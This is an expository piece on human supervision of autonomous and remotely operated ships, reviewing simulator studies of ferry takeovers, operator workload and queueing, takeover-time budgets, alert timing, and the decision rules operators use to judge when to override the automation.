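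Whether periodic checking would work on a ferry depends on how long a problem can wait. With the sailing boat, the operator has 60 seconds to respond. If she needs 20 seconds to understand what she sees, decide and take control, she has to look up within the first 40. If she checks the ferry briefly every two minutes, she has a one-in-three chance of looking up in time. To be sure, she would have to check every 40 seconds, which would leave her little time to read a book. A drone operator might lose some points while a drone waits for its next search area, but the drone can usually wait longer.

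### The Trondheim experiment

The most useful maritime experiment varied monitoring time and the number of vessels together. At the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ferries from a shore control room. They varied five factors, each with two settings:

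- *Skills:* half the participants were navigators and half were gamers.
- *Monitoring time:* people watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong.
- *Number of vessels:* they supervised one ferry or three.
- *Available time:* they had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision.
- *Decision support:* they had it or did not.

Each participant made two interventions, first a handover and then a takeover.

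Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used data from the same experiment to estimate how likely people were to make particular mistakes, and described the set-up in more detail. The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal. It travelled at 3 knots, so a crossing took about a minute. When a small boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at 5 knots. The automation could not handle two boats at once, so the second would hit the ferry unless the operator took control with a joystick. The second boat started about 50 metres away in the 20-second version and about 150 metres away in the 60-second version.

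The participants were between 18 and 65 years old, and 27 of the 32 were men. All 16 navigators held Norwegian licences, 11 of them for ships of any size. The gamers regularly played computer or console games.

### What made a difference

Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when they supervised three ferries, had 20 seconds to intervene, or lacked decision support. Longer monitoring made people more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither gamers nor navigators outperformed the other group.

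Cheng and colleagues show how large some of these effects were. They treat the decision support as a "pre-warning", an on-screen request for the operator to take control. These are the shares of trials in which people took control before the collision:

| | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, 20 seconds | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, 20 seconds | 75% | 0% |
| One ferry, 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |
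| Three ferries, 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |

With 60 seconds to take control, everyone succeeded in every condition, so the number of ferries made no difference by this measure. With 20 seconds, going from one ferry to three cut the success rate from 88% to 38%, averaging the conditions with equal weight. Removing the warning had an effect of the same size, and nobody with three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning took control in time.

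These percentages are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 25, which is consistent with only four trials per cell, and with four trials a single person changes the result by 25 percentage points. The three-ferry condition also had more boats in the canal (15, compared with fewer than ten), which may explain some of the drop. Some may also come from switching between views, because the operator could see only one ferry at a time in the main view. A different control room could reduce that switching.

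An operator who takes control before a collision may still fail to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether both boats were farther from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres, when the operator took over. By their estimate, operators took control in time and at that distance in 69% of cases when they had 60 seconds, but in only 20% when they had 20 seconds. In ten sessions the collision happened before anyone took control, and in another three it happened afterwards.

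The effect of available time is partly a result of the study's design. An operator who needs 25 seconds will succeed with a 60-second limit and fail with a 20-second one, even if equally attentive both times. Still, the comparison shows that 20 seconds leaves operators almost no time to recover if they were looking at the wrong ferry.

Cheng and colleagues compared gamers with navigators and found that experience had no detectable effect on how soon people took control (p = 0.99). But gaming could well prepare someone for the task, which was to steer a small ferry out of the way of two boats with a joystick. Experience did help the Liverpool officers, who had to judge when to turn for a ship several miles away. The canal result therefore doesn't show that a company could staff a control room for large ferries with gamers.

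### Can 30 minutes say anything about a full watch?

The experimenters chose 5 and 30 minutes because earlier research suggested that people stay vigilant for the first five minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. These durations are sensible if the aim is to catch the start of the decline. The longer condition therefore ended at about the point where Mackworth's observers had begun to get noticeably worse.

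Monitoring time had no statistically significant effect on how long people took to take control (p = 0.16). With only 16 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Cheng and colleagues did find a significant association between monitoring time and some other measures, including how much room people kept while steering. In the 20-second trials, though, half of the people who had monitored for 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had monitored for five. That comparison leaves out people who had already collided, and the groups were tiny, so it would be rash to conclude that boredom improves steering, but the significant association isn't evidence that boredom does harm either.

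A more serious problem is that the experimenters required participants to keep watching the screens. Cheng and colleagues therefore assumed that nobody would fail to monitor the screens or notice an alarm, and left both errors out of their analysis. On a real night watch, these may be the errors that boredom causes most often. The participants also knew they were in an experiment in which something was likely to happen. By the second intervention, when they had to detect the problem themselves, they had already dealt with a first one.

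The result suggests that half an hour of dull monitoring does not badly impair people's ability to act when they are looking at the screen. This counts somewhat against the depletion account, which would predict slower understanding and poorer decisions as well as missed signals. But half an hour is too short to show whether a ferry operator will be looking at the screen in the third hour of her shift. In the drone experiment, which lasted long enough to address that question, participants were often looking at something else.

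A better test would last a whole shift and include several small problems at unpredictable times, a few of them without an automated alert. It would let people behave as they do at work, including using their phones, and count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones. It would also require paying 32 licensed navigators for eight hours of mostly uneventful monitoring, which may be why nobody has published a test on this scale. The length of watches and the breaks within them are partly a staffing question.

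### How many vessels can one operator supervise?

The economic case for remote operation often depends on having fewer operators than vessels. Man and Persson, writing about control centres for electric car ferries, expect that operators may have to supervise several vessels at once. In one European design for a shore control centre, each operator had six vessels. In aviation, Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, expect a single operator to control several drones. They argue that automation will have to keep responses fast and the workload manageable.

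Researchers who study the control of robots estimate the largest number that one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vessel can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Suppose each ferry can run by itself for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's attention. While the first ferry runs by itself, she can attend to five others for two minutes each. The fan-out, which is the number of ferries she can handle, is therefore 10/2 + 1, or six.

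Six ferries that each need two minutes of the operator's attention in every 12 would fill her schedule completely. She could handle them all only if each ferry needed her just as she finished with the previous one, but problems on ships don't arise in such an orderly sequence.

Now suppose she has only three ferries, half the number that the formula allows, and each needs attention for two minutes in every 12 independently of the others. The chance that a particular ferry does not need her at a given moment is 10/12. While she is dealing with one ferry, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs her is

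1 − (10/12)² = 0.31

or 31%. With six ferries it would be 1 − (10/12)⁵, or 60%. The formula is an upper limit on how much work fits into the operator's time. It does not calculate how often a vessel will have to wait.

Queueing theory can estimate the waiting. The figures below assume that a ferry runs for ten minutes on average before it needs attention, that dealing with it takes two minutes on average, that both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and that the operator handles requests in order:

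| Ferries per operator | Time the operator is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 4 minutes |

With three ferries, the operator has nothing to do for more than half her shift, yet about a third of requests arrive while she is busy with another vessel. Those requests wait, on average, longer than the 90 seconds in which the ferry would reach the sailing boat. The same operator can therefore be underloaded and overloaded on one shift, with no change in the number of vessels. Her average workload hides both problems, and a manager who looked only at that average would conclude that she could take on a fourth ferry.

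In practice an operator can drop a routine job to deal with an emergency sooner, but only if she knows that the second ferry is in trouble. If the automation fails to recognise a sailing boat, that ferry sends no request and never joins the queue. Its neglect time, meaning how long it can safely be ignored, is also unknown because it may fail without giving any sign.

Interaction time is also easy to underestimate, because it includes catching up on a ferry that the operator has not looked at for ten minutes. If catching up takes a minute, interaction time rises from two minutes to three and the fan-out falls from six to 4.3, so she could handle at most four ferries, even if no two needed her at once. In an emergency, catching up would also use a minute of the time she has to respond.

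The assumption that the ferries need help independently of each other is probably the least realistic one. Fog can cover the whole fjord at once, Friday evening traffic affects every crossing, and a fault in the data link or a software update can affect the entire fleet in the same minute. Three ferries might then need the operator at the same time far more often than calculated, even if each needs her for only two minutes in 12 on average. A company that bases its staffing on quiet days will have too few operators when this happens.

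Evidence from ships themselves is limited. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, adapted a full ship's bridge system so that six people could monitor and control simulated unmanned cargo ships from shore. The main problems included limits on what people could perceive, slow decisions, and automation bias, a tendency to accept what the automation suggests. The operators also lacked "ship sense", the feel for a vessel that comes from being aboard. With six participants, Man and colleagues could show that these problems occur, but not how often they occur or how much each additional ship worsens them.

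*Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes a more realistic set-up in Japan. A ship streams its radar, chart, camera pictures and sound ashore, and an experienced captain monitors four vessels in a replay while wearing an eye tracker and a heart monitor. Eye tracking can measure how long the captain goes without looking at each vessel, which a company needs to know before it can trust any figure for neglect time. The replay cannot show whether the captain would have acted in time, because his actions don't affect the ships.

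## How long an operator needs to take control

The captain in Murai's replay may see within seconds that one of his four ships is in trouble, but on a real ship he would need longer to respond. Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the first visible sign of trouble if there is no alert, until the operator has effective control. It determines how early the automation must alert the operator, and therefore whether an officer can safely leave the bridge.

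### From the alarm to the turn

Suppose the ferry is in mid-fjord with its officer on call two decks below the bridge. The automation detects an echo that it cannot classify and sounds an alarm. Six things have to happen before the ferry is out of danger:

1. *Noticing the alert.* The officer hears the alarm and recognises it as a call to the bridge.
2. *Reaching the controls.* She climbs two decks. An operator ashore may only have to turn her chair, but she may also have to bring up the right ferry on the main screen.
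3. *Rebuilding the picture.* She regains situation awareness, both of the traffic and of the automation.
4. *Choosing a manoeuvre.* She decides whether to turn, slow down or let the ferry carry on.
5. *Executing it.* She switches off the autopilot and gives the order to the rudder or engines.
6. *Waiting for the vessel to respond.* The ferry starts to turn or lose speed, and some time later it is clear.

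The first five stages make up the takeover time, and the sixth depends on the vessel. A car changes direction almost as soon as the driver turns the wheel, but a loaded ship can keep going for hundreds of metres. The delay is also hard to look up for inland ships. *A proposal for standard manoeuvres and parameters*, a study of how these ships handle, concludes that designers don't know enough about manoeuvring in shallow or restricted water, where inland ships usually sail.

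The stages can overlap. The officer can start thinking on the stairs, and she can slow the ferry before she knows what the echo is, which is often a sensible way to gain time.

Researchers use different end points when they time how long a driver takes to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on automated driving. Some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, while others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. Neither end point shows whether the driver responded correctly, but Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because getting hands to the wheel is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations.

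### The deadline and the response time

Most merchant ships move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre than cars. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, argue that this makes it easier to rely on an operator who first has to find out what is going on. They define two times:

- T_DL, the response deadline, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the vessel safe by itself in a given situation.
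- T_MR, the maximum response time, is the longest time the operator will need to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act.

Safe operation then requires that

T_DL > T_MR

The comparison uses the worst case for both the automation and the operator. An operator who usually needs 40 seconds but sometimes needs four minutes has a T_MR of at least four minutes. The deadline must also leave enough time afterwards for the vessel to complete the manoeuvre. Each of the vessel's functions has its own deadline, and T_DL is the shortest of these. If the navigation software can operate unaided for 20 minutes but a battery will overheat in three, T_DL is three minutes.

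Rødseth and colleagues use the two times to define four classes of operator presence:

| Class | Where the operator is | What the automation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | At the controls all the time | It cannot keep the vessel safe alone |
| Operator assisted | Near the controls, leaving briefly when she judges it safe | It can cope for a while but cannot calculate how long |
| Autonomous control | Away, but able to return within a known time | It calculates its deadline and alerts her early enough |
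| Full autonomy | Nobody is at the controls | It handles every event that its designers expect |

They give rough T_MR values of one minute for crew who are awake but busy with something else and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep. Unlike the degree of automation, their classes do not depend on which parts of the work the machine does. On the fjord crossing, manual steering is operator exclusive and the on-call arrangement is autonomous control. An officer who supervises from the bridge but sometimes leaves it is in the operator-assisted class, where she has to guess how long she can be away.

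A vessel can pass through several of these classes on one voyage. Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway, on which the automation navigates in normal traffic but an operator takes charge in dense traffic and for berthing. When the traffic becomes too dense, the automation sends the operator a request to intervene and continues to steer while it waits. If the operator hasn't taken control by the deadline, it puts the vessel into a "minimum risk condition", for example by stopping and holding position. Rødseth and colleagues avoid the word "safe" because stopping can be dangerous, as with the ferry.

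Berthing is the easier of these changes to plan for, because the company knows when the ferry will arrive and can have the officer at the controls ten minutes beforehand. But dense traffic can build up while she is two decks below. On a ship with both a small crew and a remote operations centre, someone must also decide in advance which one takes over. *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reviews guidelines for such ships and identifies 11 situations in which control changes hands, with a suggested person or system to take over in each. For the same ship, T_MR could be a few seconds for an operator ashore and several minutes for an officer asleep on board.

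The condition fails if the automation miscalculates its deadline. When the ferry's software mistakes the sailing boat for waves, it might calculate a T_DL of 20 minutes when the real one is 60 seconds. T_MR is also difficult, because there is no natural limit to how long a person can take.

### What is known about ships

For an operator who is already at the controls, the most direct measurement comes from automated inland vessels. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found that operators needed more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. In busier water, with more ships to identify, they would probably need longer, so 20 seconds is better read as a minimum than as a T_MR. (The 20 and 60 seconds that Veitch and colleagues used in Trondheim were limits set by the experimenters, not measurements of how long people need.)

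Some designs instead keep on-call officers aboard. Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, favour this as a step towards full autonomy, because a system that can call on an officer can be simpler.

The best available figures for such an officer come from conventional ships. When a junior officer on watch meets a situation she cannot handle, she calls the master, who may be asleep or in a meeting. For the master, the ship has been running autonomously until that call, as Wróbel, Formela and colleagues point out in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a survey published in September 2025. They asked 47 masters how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest answers were 10 and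 30 minutes, respectively.

These figures are the masters' own estimates, and nobody timed them. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the masters may have misremembered, that only 37 answered every question, and that 47 people cannot represent a profession of perhaps 100,000. The estimates barely correlated with experience, so there is no sign that hiring more experienced masters would shorten the time needed.

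The masters also recalled two particular calls, their most recent and their most stressful:

| | Time the master needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The masters had less time in the stressful cases but did not recall responding any faster. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that a master comes as quickly as possible whatever the reason for the call and finds out how urgent it is on arrival. That explanation fits these two calls but is hard to reconcile with the masters' general estimate that they take twice as long to respond to routine calls as to emergencies.

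On average, the masters had five minutes to spare even in the stressful cases. But a company has to satisfy T_DL > T_MR on every occasion, and the longest emergency estimate, ten minutes, exceeds the average of 8.1 minutes available. Masters most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful situation, even though they must have dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues think the junior officers may have called the masters too late.

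An officer called by a machine could well be slower than these masters because nobody would be on the bridge to brief her. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An operator in a control room ashore would not have to walk to the bridge, but the masters gave a single figure for the walk and catching up together, so the time for catching up alone cannot be worked out from their answers.

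*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a sea trial that examined what happens between the alert and the override. Five operators in a remote operations centre thought aloud while supervising a vessel as it responded to a diver flag, which warns that someone is underwater. The researchers then interviewed them and sorted the comments by level of situation awareness. This method can show what an operator is missing while taking control, but five people are too few to establish how long operators in general will need.

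### Hands on the wheel before the driver understands

Driving researchers have timed the stages separately. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people in a driving simulator. Some drove manually, some monitored the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove at 120 km/h. Then the car asked them to take over. Among the most distracted drivers, 90% had reached each stage within these times:

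| Reaction | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked in a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

The last two rows are four to eight seconds apart, so many drivers seem to have had sole control of the car before they had checked what was beside them or how fast they were going. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of awareness, since a driver can look without taking anything in. Even the drivers who had been monitoring the road reacted later than those who had been driving. The test conditions also favoured the drivers, who knew that the car would recognise every situation it could not handle and never raise a false alarm.

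Road tests also show slow recovery. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite one in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they do in manual driving. They cite other evidence that people respond faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. In their own experiment, eight professional driving assessors rode in a car that appeared to drive itself through traffic jams. The assessors generally stayed attentive even though the rules allowed them not to watch, so short trials like this one may underestimate how long people need once the automation is familiar.

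These times in seconds should not be applied to ships. A driver is already in her seat, facing the road, and can see at once whether the car in front is braking. An officer has to judge the courses of ships that barely seem to move over several seconds, and she can see some of them only on radar. The order of events is probably the same on ships, however. A remote operator can take hold of a joystick in a moment, and a company that records this as the end of the takeover will think its operators are ready well before they are.

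A ship simulator study provides some evidence that operators know less about the ship's situation when they take control if the automation has been steering. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had people navigate a simulated coastal trading vessel along routes in the Baltic and tested their situation awareness several times. It was lower with the autopilot on than with manual steering, and lower under a high workload than under a low one. The two effects added together, so an operator who is busy with one ship while the automation steers another has both losses to make up.

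Driving studies also show that average takeover times can be misleading. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and others found a mean of 2.72 seconds across studies, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. People also vary widely under the same conditions. When Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take control in a simulator with no emergency, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The two researchers advise designers to consider this range as well as the average, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Takeover times are usually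 skewed, with most people fairly quick and a few very slow.

### One nautical mile at 24 knots

In a hypothetical case, two ships are heading straight for each other at 12 knots each, closing at 24 knots. The automation on one ship first raises the alarm when they are one nautical mile apart, 150 seconds before they would meet. If that ship needs 60 seconds to turn clear, its operator has 90 seconds to take control and give the order.

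An operator at the desk might need 5 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to reach the controls, 35 to regain an understanding of the situation, 15 to choose a manoeuvre and 5 to execute it. The total is 65 seconds, which leaves 25 to spare.

An officer who comes from elsewhere on board would act too late if she matched the masters' average estimate for an emergency. She would be ready to make a decision after 174 seconds, 24 seconds after the collision. With the same 20 seconds to choose and execute a manoeuvre, she would need 194 seconds but have only 90.

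The operator at the desk can also miss the 90-second deadline. Suppose that her takeover times average 65 seconds and are skewed, as drivers' times are. If they follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a normal curve) with a median of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, she misses the deadline in about one handover in six and needs more than 152 seconds in the slowest 1%. Since there is no true maximum, the company has to decide how many late takeovers it will accept and set T_MR accordingly.

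The operator also has to be free to respond. In the earlier queueing example, about a third of requests to an operator with three ferries had to wait, and those waits averaged 2 minutes 20 seconds. A wait that long uses up the 90 seconds before she has looked at the right ship, so T_MR for an operator shared between ships has to include waiting time.

The automation can gain time by slowing the ship while it waits, but no ship can stop instantly, and a stopped ship takes longer to get out of the way. Even if the ship could stop at the moment of the alarm, the other ship would cover the mile in 300 seconds at 12 knots. Subtracting 60 seconds for the manoeuvre would leave the officer from below 240 seconds, which is just enough time.

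### Why not sound the alarm earlier?

The range at which the first alert has to come is

range = closing speed × (takeover time + manoeuvre time)

At 24 knots, a ship travels a tenth of a nautical mile in every extra 15 seconds the officer needs to take control. An earlier alert would give the officer enough time, but the automation would have to predict further ahead without certainty about what the person steering the other ship will do. Rødseth and colleagues note that software may predict the most likely manoeuvre, but relying on that prediction may still be too risky.

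Suppose the automation predicts how far away each ship will pass, and that the typical error (one standard deviation) grows by 0.05 nautical miles for every minute it looks ahead. To catch about 95% of the ships that really are on a collision course, it has to raise an alert whenever the predicted distance is less than two standard deviations, on either side. Suppose also that the ship meets 20 others a day, whose passing distances are spread evenly up to 2.5 miles on each side. If t is the number of minutes that the automation looks ahead, then

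alerts per day = 20 × (4 × 0.05 × t) / 5 = 0.8t

The number of alerts grows in proportion to the warning time. Nearly all of them are false alarms, triggered by ships that would have passed safely.

| Operator | Takeover time | First alert needed at | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk, average | 65 seconds | 0.8 miles | 1.7 |
| At the desk, slowest 1% | 152 seconds | 1.4 miles | 2.8 |
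| From elsewhere on board, average estimate | 194 seconds | 1.7 miles | 3.4 |
| From elsewhere on board, longest estimate | 620 seconds | 4.5 miles | 9.1 |

The last two rows use the masters' emergency estimates plus 20 seconds for choosing and executing a manoeuvre. For its on-call officer to arrive in time even when she is slow, a company would have to call her to the bridge about nine times a day, and almost all of those calls would be unnecessary.

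The officer may then stop hurrying. Liang and colleagues cite a finding that drivers can mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. They also report that people given more time tend to use more of it. Drivers who have very little time respond quickly but control the car poorly. Extra time improves the outcome up to a point, after which it brings little benefit and can make the outcome worse. If the officer starts waiting two minutes to see whether the alarm clears by itself, the first alert has to come at 5.3 miles to make up for the delay, and she gets about 11 alerts a day. Staged warnings, such as those described in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (Hornig, Moser and colleagues, 2024), may reduce this problem.

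For cars, Liang and colleagues propose a time budget that adapts to the driver. The system would predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. A ship could do something similar if it could detect where the officer was, alerting her later when she is at the desk and earlier when she is not. On the ship in the table, if the company designs for slow responses, the rate of alerts would roughly triple when she went down to her cabin.

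## How operators decide whether to intervene

An officer who reaches the controls in time can still make the wrong choice. She may let the automation follow a dangerous plan, or override one that would have worked. Calling her earlier gives her more time to decide, but more of the plans she has to judge are then harmless.

### Fifty-six decisions in a fjord

A Norwegian simulator experiment from 2024 measured both kinds of mistake. Seven deck officers each supervised a simulated 80-metre container ship crossing Storfjorden where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide. The researchers based eight scenarios on challenging encounters from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings. Each officer completed all eight in random order, for a total of 56 runs.

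Each run began when the automation notified the officer, who had not been watching, of a possible conflict. She came onto the bridge and found the automation's plan on an electronic chart, with the original route as a solid line and any proposed detour as a dotted red one. In some scenarios the plan was to keep the same course and speed because the other ships had to give way. The autopilot would carry out any detour one to two minutes after the notification unless she took control. The automation was a mock-up, and the researchers had prepared its plans, some good and some poor.

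*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment. The seven participants were final-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea. They were told to imagine being in charge of eight ships from a remote operations centre, knowing where each ship was but not what was happening around it.

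Three experts independently judged whether the officer ought to intervene in each scenario. Comparing her choice with their verdict gives four possible results:

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer intervenes | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Officer does not intervene | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A needed intervention that comes too late counts as a false negative. Three measures follow from the counts:

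sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Sensitivity is the share of needed interventions that the officer makes in time, and specificity is the share of sound plans that she leaves alone. Accuracy is the share of all her decisions that match the experts' verdict. The 56 runs happened to produce as many true positives as true negatives, and as many false positives as false negatives, so the three measures were equal and half the runs needed an intervention. An officer who always or never intervened would have scored 50% for accuracy.

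One officer intervened in seven of the eight scenarios. This officer caught all four dangerous or inferior plans (100% sensitivity) but left only one of the four sound plans alone (25% specificity), for an accuracy of 63%. Another officer intervened only twice, missing at least two of the four plans that needed it. If both interventions were right, this officer's accuracy was 75%, higher than the first officer's. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety because a missed danger lowers it no more than an unnecessary intervention does. The officer with the highest accuracy did well on both sensitivity and specificity.

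Accuracy varied even more between scenarios than between officers. In one scenario, all seven officers correctly intervened, so accuracy was 100%. In another it was 29%, because five of the seven overrode a plan that the experts considered sound. In that scenario, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship although the collision regulations required the cruise ship to give way, so an officer who expected everyone to follow the regulations would have mispredicted the ferry's movements.

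Officers generally did well when the traffic was simple. If one ship is approaching from starboard and the dotted line bends to starboard, the officer can infer that the automation has detected the ship and will give way. With several ships, the same line can have more than one meaning. Madsen and colleagues describe a scenario with two ships approaching from starboard, in which participants thought the automation would turn to port and pass ahead of both. It would instead have passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other.

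### What followed unnecessary interventions

In the cruise ship scenario, two of the five unnecessary interventions brought the officer's ship dangerously close to another vessel, so an unnecessary intervention can do more harm than a few minutes' delay. Interviews afterwards showed that the officers had not noticed the danger and believed they had handled the situation adequately, so they would have learned nothing from these runs.

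Several officers who intervened unnecessarily accepted the plan but wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner, which they could only do by taking control. These interventions count as false positives in the experiment, but a button for starting the approved manoeuvre at once would have prevented them. Other interventions may have come from mistrust. The fastest came 15 seconds after the notification, which is very little time to work out what several ships are doing.

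The researchers also asked the officers how well they had understood the automation's reasoning. Their answers weren't clearly related to how often they intervened or were right, so a company can't find its best supervisors by asking them whether they understand the system. Better explanations may help, but in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) observed a tendency toward passive decision-making when they added information to the display.

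### Seven officers and three experts

With seven officers, one different answer changes a scenario's accuracy by 14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 29% figure runs from about 4% to 71%. The officers were also new to such a system and might have improved with practice. The experiment shows that people with similar training can respond very differently to the same eight situations, but not how common each style is among working officers.

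Some kind of expert judgement is hard to avoid because nobody has written a full specification of safe navigation, and asking three experts separately guards against one person's habits. But the method leaves out any scenario on which the experts disagree. Those are likely to be the borderline cases that operators find hardest to decide, so the results may make the task look easier than it is. The experts can also replay a scenario, while the officers had a minute or two and saw it once.

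Experts can also agree and still be wrong. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* notes that research has found limits to the reliability of experts' assessments in simulators. Local custom adds another difficulty because it can differ from the regulations. In *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a set of slides on his research among Norwegian seafarers, Aalberg reports that some ferry captains give way to large cruise ships even when the regulations require the cruise ship to wait. They told him that blindly following the regulations in those waters could put them in danger. An expert who knew this custom might judge the cruise-ship scenario differently from one who knew only the regulations.

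Most importantly, the experts judged intervention "needed" for four poor plans that, according to Madsen and colleagues, would not have caused a collision, although better solutions existed. If so, an officer who let one of them proceed accepted an inferior manoeuvre but would not have hit anything. The measured sensitivity would then be weak evidence of how often officers would fail to prevent an accident.

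Researchers can use a simulator to check the experts' judgements. Because the automation's plan is fixed, they can rerun each scenario with nobody intervening and compare how close the ships come with and without the officer's intervention. This would show whether the intervention had made the ship safer or less safe, but it would not settle every case, since a reckless manoeuvre can still end well.

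### When few alerts need an intervention

Half the plans in the experiment needed an intervention. A company would be very unlikely to put such a poor system into service, and how much an officer's interventions help depends heavily on the share of plans that need one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ferry's automation raises 1,000 alerts and 50 of them (5%) need an intervention. With a sensitivity of 80%, the officer intervenes in 40 of those 50 and misses ten. With a specificity of 80%, she leaves 760 of the other 950 alone and intervenes unnecessarily in 190. Only 40 of her 230 interventions, or about 17%, are needed.

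The table shows what happens to the same officer when the automation is better or worse:

| Alerts that need an intervention | Needed interventions made | Needed interventions missed | Unnecessary interventions | Share of interventions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 | 199 | 2% |

The operator's judgement is equally good in every row. As the automation improves, she has fewer dangerous plans to catch and more safe ones to override by mistake, so nearly all of her interventions become unnecessary. An experiment in which half the plans are poor will therefore make any supervisor's interventions look far more useful than they would be in service.

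In the middle row, an officer who never intervened would have an accuracy of 95%, compared with 80% for the one who intervened 230 times, but she would let all 50 dangerous plans run. Whether the 40 rescues are worth 190 unnecessary interventions depends on how much harm each rescue prevents and each unnecessary intervention causes. If every rescue prevents one accident, the officer who intervenes does more good than harm as long as fewer than 40 of the 190 unnecessary interventions, or about one in five, cause an accident of the same kind. In the cruise-ship scenario, two of the five unnecessary interventions ended dangerously close to another vessel, but that was the hardest scenario for the officers and neither led to a collision.

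### How sure she has to be

The same comparison gives a rule for a single decision. Let p be the probability that the automation is wrong and an intervention is needed. Let c be the cost of an unnecessary intervention and L the harm that a needed one prevents. If the officer intervenes, her expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because she loses c whenever the automation was right. If she doesn't, it is p × L. She should intervene when

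p × L > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (c + L)

This is the rule for β from signal detection theory, rewritten as a probability. If L is much larger than c, a small doubt is enough to justify intervening, even if the officer believes the automation is probably right.

In these invented cases, L is always 100 and c depends on what the officer would have to do:

| Intervention | c | Threshold for p |
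|---|---|---|
| Slowing down in open water | 1 | 1% |
| Turning in busy traffic | 10 | 9% |
| Stopping in a strong current near other ships | 50 | 33% |

The officer also has to estimate p, the probability that a plan is wrong. In the earlier example, 230 plans looked wrong to her and 40 of them were, so p is 17% when a plan looks wrong. Of the 770 that looked sound, 10 were wrong, so p is 1.3% even when she sees no problem.

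In busy traffic she should trust her own judgement, because 17% is above the 9% threshold and 1.3% is below it. In open water both figures are above the 1% threshold, so she should slow down after every alert, whatever she thinks of the plan. The company could then have the automation slow the ferry, giving her more time to look at the situation. In the strong current both figures are below the 33% threshold, so she should leave the automation alone even when its plan looks wrong to her.

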